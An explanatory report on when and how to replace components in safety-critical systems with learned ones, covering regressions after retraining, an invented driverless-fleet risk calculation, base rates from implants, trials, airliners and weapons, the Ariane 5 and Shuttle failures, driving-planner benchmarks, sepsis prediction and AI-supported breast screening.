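# When and how to adopt new learned components in safety-critical systems

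## What is being decided when a new learned component is ready?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, damage property or the environment, or end in catastrophe, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems. For decades engineers built such systems from hardware and hand-written software. Since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier methods had, they have also used components that learn their behaviour from data, in fields including medical imaging, driving and avionics.

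Eventually, the team behind a safety-critical system has a newer learned component ready to replace one already in use. The newer component may be better, but it may also fail in ways that nobody has seen yet. The team has to decide whether to switch, how fast, and on what evidence. Waiting is also a choice, and if the newer component would have prevented injuries, waiting allows them to happen.

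### Terms

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that engineers wrote, such as the detector that finds road signs in a car's camera images. The incumbent is the component now in service, together with its operating record. An example is software that has marked suspicious areas on a hospital's mammograms for five years. A candidate is a proposed replacement, such as a new network trained on many more mammograms.

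In an incremental change, developers intend to keep most of the incumbent's design and behaviour. For example, a manufacturer might retrain the mammogram software on images from a new model of scanner. Regulators expect such changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers planned changes to AI functions in medical devices. The National Law Review notes that these functions may need repeated adjustment to work at their best.

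A system's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks in which it is allowed to work. A driver assistance system's domain might be freeways in daytime and good weather. The National Academies point out that if the car uses a learned component to check for fog or rain, that component will sometimes be wrong, and the car can then leave its domain without warning.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a road-sign detector and stresses that the argument holds only in its stated context. Evidence that a car detects British stop signs in time would not support the same claim in Japan.

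A mishap is the harmful event that an assessor counts, such as an injury crash for a car or a missed cancer for a screening tool. Counting mishaps is a simplification, since the National Academies define safety risk by the severity of harm as well as its frequency. They define safety as risk below a tolerable limit, and reject the idea that a system is either safe or unsafe. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to agree on this limit, which differs from one use to another. It can be loose enough to reduce safety or strict enough to hold back innovation.

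### Why a learned component is harder to judge than written code

Two methods used for written code don't transfer well to learned components. To check written code, an engineer can start from a requirement, find the lines that implement it, and test them. Good programmers also keep each part of a program behind a fixed interface, so that changing one part doesn't affect the rest.

A learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete. Paterson and colleagues count over six million values in a single frame of HD video, so no team can collect every input that a car might meet. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. The National Academies warn that some learning methods make this hard to achieve. Koopman and Wagner observe in *Challenges in Autonomous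 Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the requirements are implicit in the training data, so a reviewer cannot read them directly.

Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues remark in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that developers use machine learning in exactly those cases where nobody can write down the desired behaviour. Written driving rules also have gaps, because situations arise on the road that no rule-writer thought of. But when a rule-based planner does something odd, an engineer can usually find the rule that caused it.

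Rare inputs are a separate difficulty because training normally minimises the average error over the whole data set, and a network can lower that average by doing well on common cases at the expense of uncommon ones. A network can also learn the wrong cue. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background; it would have scored well on a test set in which most of the bears were in snow. Developers can address these problems by dividing the operating domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a crosswalk or a merge onto an expressway, and setting a separate error target for each. They can also add a detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar inputs. However, the detector's measured accuracy is a reliable guide only if the unfamiliar inputs in its test set resemble those it will meet in use, which nobody can establish before deployment.

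When a model is retrained, a change to one input, one training setting or the selection of data can alter how it uses all its other inputs. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model's mistakes can change even when developers change nothing on purpose. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image-recognition networks with the same design and training data, which differed only in the random numbers from which training began. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Training adjusts a network in many small steps from its random start, and different starts lead to different solutions with about the same average error but different individual mistakes.

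A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. When Yan and colleagues retrained a smaller network, the error rate hardly changed (30.24% before, 30.29% after), but 6.44% of the test images were regressions. If the two versions had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been about 21%, so most errors were shared. They then added a penalty for departing from the old network's output, with extra weight on images the old network had classified correctly. Regressions fell to 2.35%, with a nearly unchanged error rate of 30.47%.

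These percentages come from networks that got three in ten photographs wrong, and they should not be applied to cars. A wrong label in one video frame is also unlikely on its own to cause a crash, because the car sees the same object in many frames and often through several sensors. The warning about averages still applies, because an unchanged or even improved error rate does not show which cases have become worse.

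### What "new" can mean

Developers use the word "new" for changes of very different size. The table gives a rough order, from the smallest to the largest.

| What is new | Example | What comes into doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A pedestrian detector after retraining with last winter's recordings | Which individual cases it gets right |
| Model design | A larger type of network for the same detector | Also its typical kinds of error, which engineers had come to know |
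| Task | A detector that must now recognise e-scooters as well | Performance on the old categories |
| Operating domain | A scan reader from a university hospital, now in a veterans' hospital | Every error rate measured on the earlier patients |
| Boundaries between components | One network in place of a car's detectors, data fusion and planner | Tests and safety arguments for the separate parts |

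Even the change in the top row causes regressions. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes the usual method, in which developers add new data to the old and retrain from the same starting model. Overall performance improves, but many previously correct answers become wrong. A better design does not prevent this either. Yan and colleagues found that moving from AlexNet to a far more accurate network still caused regressions on about 3% of images.

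Widening a component's task seems to hurt its performance on the old cases. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) added new categories to an ImageNet classifier. Among test images from the old categories, 9.15% were regressions, and the error rate on those categories rose from 25.55% to 28.40%. Part of their explanation is that more categories have to share the same space, which shrinks the margins between neighbours, so a slight shift in a boundary can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A training method that protects the old margins reduced regressions to about 6%.

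Commercial releases often change data, design and training method together, and a new version can be more accurate on average yet fail on cases the old one handled. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of openly available language models. In the five updates within the same model family that it tested most closely, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On a small set of programming problems, the older versions had each solved between 43 and 125, and each successor failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The samples are small, and these models were not controlling vehicles.

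Moving a learned component to a new operating domain can be a large step even if the developers don't change it. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital with many veterans or rural patients. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate goes up.

The bottom row of the table describes a different kind of change. In the typical driving system that the National Academies describe, eight separate vision components feed modules that combine their outputs and locate the car. Planning components then choose a path, and a control module carries it out. A team can measure the sign detector alone, or test the planner with a perfect list of objects. If one network goes straight from camera images to steering and braking, the team loses these places to test unless the developers build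 in substitutes. A requirement such as "detect stop signs at 60 metres" then no longer applies to a specific component.

There is a serious argument against changing only one component at a time. Sculley and colleagues describe how a component can adapt to faults in the one that feeds it, so that correcting those faults can make the whole system worse, a state they call an "improvement deadlock". For example, a planner adapted to late detections may brake oddly when detections arrive on time. Training the whole chain jointly is one way to solve this, and a team that can only change one part at a time may be stuck with a mediocre system.

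### Four options for an invented fleet

An invented example helps to compare the choices. A fleet of 4,000 driverless cars, each covering 150 miles a day, drives 600,000 miles a day. The incumbent planner, the part that decides each car's path and speed, follows rules that engineers wrote. With it, the fleet has 2 injury crashes per million miles, or 1.2 a day and 438 a year. The candidate to replace it is a learned planner.

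The operator can keep the component already in use, which has a known record. That record becomes a less reliable guide as new kinds of vehicle appear on the road, and the National Academies regard continual adaptation as a requirement for systems in such open settings.

Developers can improve the incumbent in small steps by adding or adjusting rules. If the incumbent is learned, they can retrain it instead, and can sometimes protect the cases that matter most. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an update to a Fujitsu model for car images that had to avoid regressions in one particular class. The researchers did this by changing the objective of an existing repair technique, but they note that regressions are generally hard to suppress in the way developers expect.

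The operator can adopt the candidate in stages, first giving it control of a small pilot group of cars and then widening its use when set conditions are met. Two planners then run side by side for months, and both need maintenance. Leaving old code in a live system is also risky. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

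Or it can replace the planner in all 4,000 cars at once. If the candidate is better, every car benefits from the first day and there is only one version to maintain, but if it is worse, every passenger is exposed to the added risk.

### Three unknowns

The choice turns on how good each component is, how soon somebody would notice a fault, and how easily the operator can undo the change. For the fleet, one line of arithmetic connects them:

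extra crashes = share of fleet switched × miles per day × (candidate's crash rate − incumbent's crash rate) × days until the old planner is back

A negative result means crashes avoided. Suppose the candidate's true rate is 4 injury crashes per million miles, and restoring the old planner takes 30 days. Switching the whole fleet would cause 36 extra injury crashes, while switching a pilot group of 40 cars would cause 0.36. If the true rate is instead 1 per million, a full switch would prevent 18 crashes over the same 30 days, and the pilot group would prevent 0.18. In that case, limiting the switch to the pilot group would result in nearly 18 more injury crashes than switching the whole fleet.

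The operator does not know which of these cases it is in, because injury crashes are so rare that even a long test drive leaves the rate uncertain. The incumbent's rate matters just as much. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, according to figures that the National Academies quote, so a candidate for a flight control system has very little room to improve. Each component may also be better at different things, which a single rate does not show. Sending each case to the version that handles it best requires a reliable way of telling the cases apart. Sheng and Lu tried routing the riskiest tenth of requests back to the older language model, and found that the best warning signal changed with the task and the update. Rerouting helped only where the regressions it fixed outnumbered the new model's correct answers that it discarded.

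How soon a fault is discovered depends partly on which option the operator chooses. If the operator switches the whole fleet, a rate of 4 per million means 72 injury crashes in a month instead of the expected 36, and someone will investigate. Forty cars at the incumbent's rate would have about one injury crash every 83 days, so a doubled rate could go unnoticed for a long time. A small pilot group limits harm but slows discovery, unless the operator watches for more common signs of trouble such as hard braking. Running the candidate in shadow mode, where it produces outputs while the incumbent keeps control, can reveal some faults earlier. In medicine the delay can be even longer, because a cancer that the software missed may not be found until the patient's next examination.

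Rollback, the return to the previous version after a release, gets harder as other parts of the system come to depend on the new version. For a learned planner delivered as a software download, it may take only a day at first. But if engineers have since tuned the braking controller to the learned planner's smoother paths, the old planner may work badly with it, and the operator has to restore both. Keeping a frozen copy of the complete old system solves this, but that copy has to be maintained. If new cars leave the factory without a sensor that the old planner needs, those cars have no earlier version to return to.

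## How often do new systems do worse than the ones they replace?

Before the fleet operator has any driving data on its learned planner, it can make a starting estimate of the risk from how often replacements in other fields did worse. This requires studies that start with a list of replacements and count both the good and bad results. A few such studies exist for implants, medical treatments, aircraft and weapons, though the new part was usually a device, a drug or ordinary engineering rather than a learned component.

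### Implants and medical treatments

Artificial joints, like safety-critical components, stay in service for years. Their failures are easy to count because a surgeon has to operate again, which is called a revision. *What is the benefit of introducing new hip and knee prostheses?* (Anand, Graves and colleagues, 2011) used a national Australian database to follow every hip and knee prosthesis that entered the market from 2003 to 2007 and that surgeons had used at least 100 times. It compared them with the combined results of the three best established prostheses with at least five years of follow-up.

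Nine of the 33 new hip implants and eight of the 28 new knee implants had a significantly higher revision rate than established ones. None of the 61 had a lower rate. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would make one or two of 61 equally good implants look worse, so most of the 17 higher rates are probably real.

The absence of winners is harder to interpret, because revisions are rare in the first years. Suppose surgeons fit 100 patients with a new hip and follow them for three years, and 1% of established hips need revision each year. If the new hip were only as good, we would expect three revisions, but there would be none about 5% of the time. Even a hip that never needed revision could therefore hardly be shown to be better. The comparison was also demanding: it suits a hospital that already uses one of the three best models, but a hospital with a mediocre model might have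 gained from some of the 44 new models that were not clearly worse.

Continuing to use an established implant does not guarantee the same results. The article *The Australian Orthopaedic Association National Joint Replacement Registry* notes that small changes in design or changes in manufacturing have altered how established prostheses perform.

Randomised trials give a fairer comparison, since chance decides which patient gets which treatment. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) combined 743 publicly funded trials, mostly of cancer treatments, with 297,744 patients in total. It included only complete series of trials that were on record from the start, so disappointing trials counted even if they were unpublished.

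Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and slightly fewer than half did worse. Averaged over all trials, the ratio of bad outcomes under the new treatment to those under the old was 0.91 (99% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95). For deaths it was 0.95 (0.92 to 0.98). Few new treatments were much better, and the success rate had not changed in half a century. If the learned planner reduced injury crashes by the same 9%, the fleet would have about 399 a year instead of 438, a difference too small to detect in a pilot group of 40 cars.

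The near-even split partly reflects medical ethics. Doctors may assign patients at random only if they are truly unsure which treatment is better, so the figures should exclude treatments that experts expected to be clearly better. The figures also come from less than 1% of all randomised trials, and from public funders only. An earlier analysis of published trials, which Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, found that new treatments did better in 56% of trials with government or non-profit sponsors and in 74% of those with commercial sponsors. Companies may pick better candidates, but they may also choose weaker treatments to compare against or leave failures unpublished. The same doubt applies when a car company compares its new planner with its old one.

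### Successive generations of airliners

Airliners have the best long-run record of any field here. The table gives the fatal accident rate at the end of the curve for each of the four generations of jets in Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026).

| Generation | In service from | Main novelty | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems, with dials and gauges | 2.45 |
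| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Envelope protection is software that stops the aircraft from leaving its safe range of speeds and angles. Each rate in the table is a ten-year average. The ten years end in 2025 for the two newest generations, and for the older ones they end when traffic on those aircraft had fallen to just over a million flights a year.

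Better aircraft were not the only reason for the decline. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2015* also points to progress in simulators, airports, air traffic control and weather forecasting over the same decades. The comparison between the third and fourth generations is more convincing, because both flew in the same years. The largest drop was in fatal accidents from loss of control in flight, which the new technology was meant to prevent. These were 91% less frequent in the fourth generation than in the third, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* lists none for fourth-generation aircraft in the last decade.

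Airbus has an interest in this result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Its figures leave out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would add only about 0.005 to the fourth generation's rate. For the question of replacement, it matters more that Airbus counts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation. The MAX entered service in 2017 as a revision of a much older design with a long record. Boeing had added a flight control function that could push the nose down on the reading of a single faulty sensor. This incremental change introduced a new way for the aircraft to crash, and two of them did so within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

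The table contains little information about the first years of a new generation, which matter most to an early buyer. Airbus starts each curve in the tenth year after a generation enters service, so the fourth generation's curve begins in 1997. There is little evidence about the earlier years. On Aviation Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, a user interpreted a 2014 chart from the insurer Allianz as showing that the newest generation had more accidents per departure than most of its predecessors for a year or two, and fewer afterwards. Another user replied that the numbers were too small to draw good conclusions from. If airlines make 100,000 flights with a new type in its first year, a single accident gives a rate of 10 per million, and no accident gives a rate of zero. Airbus treats a rate as meaningful only from about a million flights a year. New generations of airliner clearly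 became safer than the old ones, but we can't tell from these figures whether they were more dangerous at first.

### Weapons programmes and unproven technology

*Defense Acquisitions* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, assessed 52 weapons programmes. It counted a technology as mature if the technology had already worked in the environment where the weapon would operate. Programmes that began with only mature technologies overran their first full estimate of research and development cost by 4.8% on average, while those that began with immature ones overran it by 34.9%.

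The Department of Defense objected that its own policy set a lower standard, requiring only a demonstration in a "relevant" environment. GAO found an overrun of 18.8% for programmes that met that standard. More thorough demonstration at the start was associated with smaller overruns. GAO's next annual assessment found a similar gap, 2.6% against 32.3%, but it probably covered many of the same programmes.

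The contrast is based on few cases, because only 10% of programmes in the 2006 assessment, about five at most, had fully mature technology at the start. Programmes that depend on unproven technology are also likely to be more ambitious, which can raise costs by itself.

More importantly, GAO measured overruns in money and time, not accidents, so its figures can't show whether a new weapon worked worse than the old one. GAO granted that the country may still get superior weapons. The figures do show how unreliable a plan becomes when it depends on technology that nobody has tried in real conditions. The Air Force first planned to buy five satellites for one infrared warning system at about $816 million each, and later planned to buy three at about $3.4 billion each. Overruns also tend to appear late. In 29 programmes that had completed development, costs grew by 28.3%, and 19.7 percentage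 points of that growth came after the main design review, roughly halfway through development. The fleet operator could likewise have to run two planners side by side for much longer than its budget allows.

### Two failures in detail

Averages don't explain how a replacement goes wrong. Two well-documented software failures do, and in both of them old code played a part.

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. Much of the system's software came from Ariane 4, Ariane 5's successful predecessor. One part aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which had let launch teams on earlier Ariane rockets resume an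 interrupted countdown quickly. It served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the developers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

The alignment code calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a 16-bit format, whose maximum value is 32,767. The number had always stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit roughly 37 seconds after engine ignition. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned, without taking Ariane 5's flight path into account, that physical limits or a wide margin would keep the other three in range.

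The unit shut down in response to the error. That would have made sense after a random hardware fault, because a backup unit could have taken over. But the backup ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side. The rocket turned sharply, aerodynamic forces tore it apart, and it self-destructed.

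The board concluded that a realistic ground test would have found the fault. The project had never run the real unit against a simulated Ariane 5 flight. Its full simulations used a stand-in, partly because engineers considered the unit already proven. The unit's record on Ariane 4 was good evidence for similar flights, but nobody had checked how far it applied to Ariane 5. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that whether a program fails can depend entirely on the inputs it has received. The uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive and which of them cause failure. A second copy offers no protection when both copies receive the same inputs.

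The Space Shuttle's fault was much harder to catch. On 10 April 1981, NASA called off Columbia's first launch because its computers would not synchronise. Four ran the primary flight software. A fifth ran a backup program that a separate team had written, and it had to follow the other four's data traffic so that it could take over. John Garman, a NASA software manager, described the fault in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981).

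When the first primary computer started up, it used a queue of scheduled events to set the timing of its regular tasks. Programmers expected the queue to be empty at that moment. About two years before the launch, they made a change to a start-up routine that put a delay into the queue. This did no harm until they adjusted the length of the delay about a year later. From then on, each start-up had a 1-in-67 chance of setting some tasks one cycle too early. On the planned launch day, the backup computer ignored data that arrived earlier than expected. NASA restarted the computers, and Columbia flew two days later.

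A tester who started the Shuttle's system 50 times would still have had a 47% chance of never seeing the fault. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would have required about 200 starts. On Ariane 5, a single test with the right flight path would have been enough. A plan for testing a replacement therefore needs both realistic conditions and many repetitions. The Shuttle's fault came from two small changes that seemed harmless when programmers made them. It caused a delay but no injuries, partly because the separately written backup reacted to the bad timing while Columbia was still on the ground.

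### The second-system effect and Gall's claim

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, described the "second-system effect" in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Designers keep their first system simple because they know they lack experience, then put all the ideas they left out into their second system, which becomes bloated. OS/360, for example, permanently used 26 bytes of memory just to change the date correctly on 31 December in leap years, a job Brooks would have left to the computer's operator. He advised managers to choose a chief designer who had already built at least two systems.

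John Gall, a paediatrician, claimed more broadly in *Systemantics* (1977) that every complex system that works evolved from a simple system that worked. He also claimed that a complex system designed from scratch never works and that repairs can't make it work.

Neither author counted cases, so both ideas are best treated as hypotheses. The second generation of airliners had less than half the fatal accident rate of the first, contrary to what a simple reading of Brooks would predict. This is a weak test, because he was writing about a designer's second project, and an industry's second generation involves many designers. A proper test would need the career history of each design team, which none of the studies above recorded.

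GAO's figures give Gall's claim some support, since programmes that built on proven technology kept much closer to their plans. Airliners also developed from earlier airliners. But "never" is too strong if, as GAO allows, programmes that began with immature technology can still deliver superior weapons. The claim is also hard to refute, because a defender can find a simpler ancestor for almost anything that works. And a system developed from a working one can still fail, as Ariane 5 did on its first flight because of a part inherited from its predecessor. For the fleet operator, Gall's rule favours building up the learned planner from a limited version that already drives well, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate how likely a larger step is to fail.

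### Missing cases

Ariane 5 and the Shuttle are in the textbooks because their failures were public, while rockets whose reused software worked get little attention. The two cases help show how replacements fail, but we can't estimate from them how often this happens. Two failures could be two in ten replacements or two in ten thousand, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many comparable replacements took place.

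Other omissions make new systems look better than they are. Developers abandon many of the worst ideas before release, so records of systems in service leave them out. Airliner statistics, for example, cover only certified designs. In the Australian study, Anand and colleagues left out most of the new prostheses because surgeons had used each of them fewer than 100 times. If surgeons dropped some of these after bad early results, the true share of new prostheses that performed poorly was higher than 17 in 61. If those models simply sold badly, the omission may not matter.

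A count of failures can also mix systems that have early problems with systems that stay worse than the ones they replaced. Ariane 5 flew 117 times before it retired in 2023 and suffered two total losses, both on the first flight of a new version of the rocket. Engineers found and corrected the faults. Some hip replacement designs, however, remained inferior. The Australian Orthopaedic Association's *Australian joint replacement registry reaches milestone in reporting* lists reduced use of metal-on-metal joints, hip resurfacing and exchangeable necks among the biggest factors in the country's improved hip results. Patients who already had one of these implants could not have it fixed with a software update.

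The difference is large for the fleet. In the earlier example, a full switch to a planner with 4 injury crashes per million miles causes 36 extra crashes in 30 days. If engineers then correct the fault and the rate falls to 1 per million, the fleet avoids 18 crashes in every further 30 days, and by day 90 the avoided crashes equal the extra ones in number. If the rate stays at 4 per million, the extra crashes reach 108 by the same day. The crash count on day 30 is the same in both cases, so the operator needs other evidence to judge which case it faces, such as whether its engineers have found the cause and can show that their correction removes it.

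## How have learned components compared with the methods they replaced?

Nobody seems to have counted how often learned components turn out better or worse than the methods they replace, as others have for new implants and medical treatments. But researchers have compared individual components directly with older methods in driving, hospital care, cancer screening and weather forecasting. The results range from a hospital model that missed most of the patients it should have found to a weather model that beats one of the world's best physics-based systems.

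### Driving planners

The comparison closest to the fleet's choice uses nuPlan, a public simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The simulator gives a planner control of one car for a 15-second scene and scores it from 0 to 100 on progress, comfort, speed and how close it came to a collision. An at-fault collision usually reduces the scene's score to zero.

In 2023, 25 teams entered a competition on nuPlan. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the winning entry, which they built on a rule more than twenty years old. This rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead:

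acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap and s* the safety margin. Engineers choose the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ. On an empty road the car speeds up until it approaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to s*, the last term equals 1 and the car can't accelerate.

Dauner and colleagues added a search to this rule. Their planner, PDM-Closed, generates 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each path for four seconds and picks the one with the best score, but brakes hard if the simulation shows even that path ending in a collision within two seconds. The competition entry also had a learned part that barely affected the driving. It predicted where the human driver had gone. The competition scored the accuracy of these predictions separately, but this accuracy turned out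 to be a poor guide to driving skill.

On Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes, PDM-Closed scored 93 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 92 when they reacted to the planner. The best learned planner scored 73 and 72. Even IDM without the search did better, with 76 and 77. Nobody had noticed this earlier because most researchers compared learned planners only with other learned planners, as Dauner and colleagues point out.

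Learned planners have improved a great deal since then. The table gives scores collected in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) for Val14 and for interPlan, a harder set of unusual scenes such as crashed cars in the lane or a pedestrian stepping into the road.

| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
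| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | not given | 93.8 | not given |
| FlowDrive with added rules | Combined | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Combined | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

FlowDrive, which learned by imitating human drivers, nearly matches PDM-Closed in replayed traffic but trails it by about seven points when other cars react. GIGAFLOW, which trained in simulated traffic with other learning drivers and used no nuPlan data, beats PDM-Closed. Its developers have not released the model, so outsiders can't easily repeat the result.

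On Test14-hard, a set of difficult driving scenes, the learned Flow Planner scores higher than the rule-based PDM-Closed in replayed traffic but lower in traffic that reacts. *G2DP* (2026) reports scores of 76 in replayed traffic and 70 in reacting traffic for Flow Planner. *FlowDrive* (2025) reports 65 and 75 for PDM-Closed.

Part of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed's lead in reactive traffic may come from the simulator, where the other cars follow the same IDM rule that it uses. PDM-Closed also chooses paths with a scoring function much like the benchmark's. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-driven traffic with more realistic learned traffic, the advantage of rule-based planners did not carry over. But *RAD-LAD* (2026) notes that the harder tests partly expose limits specific to PDM-Closed's design, which never changes lanes, for example. *RAD-LAD* reports that its new rule-based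 planner, which replans its route as it drives, clearly outperforms PDM-Closed.

Combined planners now have the best scores in the table. Le Large and colleagues' system uses PDM-Closed and FlowDrive to generate one path each at every step, rejects any path that would cause a collision, and chooses the better of the rest. On interPlan, it scored ten points more than either planner alone. In the scenes with crashed cars, it scored 30 and each planner alone scored zero, but there were only ten such scenes.

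All these results come from simulation, where the planner gets an exact map and the true position of every object. Robotaxi companies have crash records from real roads, but these are used to compare whole vehicles with human drivers and can't show whether a learned planner is safer than a rule-based one.

### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

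Researchers often judge a sepsis prediction model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's model across 38,455 hospital stays, well below the developer's own figure. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the findings.

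The two sides had measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a warning could count as correct even if it came too late to help. The model's AUC also varied between hospitals, from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to figures cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

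Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The hospitals had switched their alerts to the new version but kept the old one running silently, so both scored the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version was better at every site and every alert threshold.

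This comparison may favour the new version a little. The researchers counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to do both. Only the new version's alerts reached the doctors. But the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

The new version still produces many false alarms because sepsis is rare. In the study's University of Michigan data, about 41 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis. At a threshold that catches 60% of these, the model flags about 25 of them. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 959 visits, or about 163, so only about one flag in eight is correct.

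Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, tested the new version of the sepsis prediction model before any doctor saw its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) followed 198,494 visits and found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three common definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were probably easy to rule out. The overall figure would therefore mislead a hospital that cares mainly about admitted patients.

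Replacement has been slow. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original. If the results at the four sites hold elsewhere, patients in the organisations still using the original have a worse warning system than they could have. But all four sites had trained the new version on local data, so the study can't show how it performs without that step.

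### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is a strong baseline for comparison. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this standard or to reading with AI support. The screening took place between April 2021 and December 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI therefore replaced the second reader in most cases, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

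The researchers checked safety before the trial was complete. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but there was no sign that AI was causing radiologists to miss cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the full trial the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, and that AI support reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

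Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit, because some might never have harmed the patient. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) followed the women for two years to count these cancers. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026).

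ecancer presented this as a 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, it means roughly 82 interval cancers instead of 93, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse than two radiologists, and it did show that.

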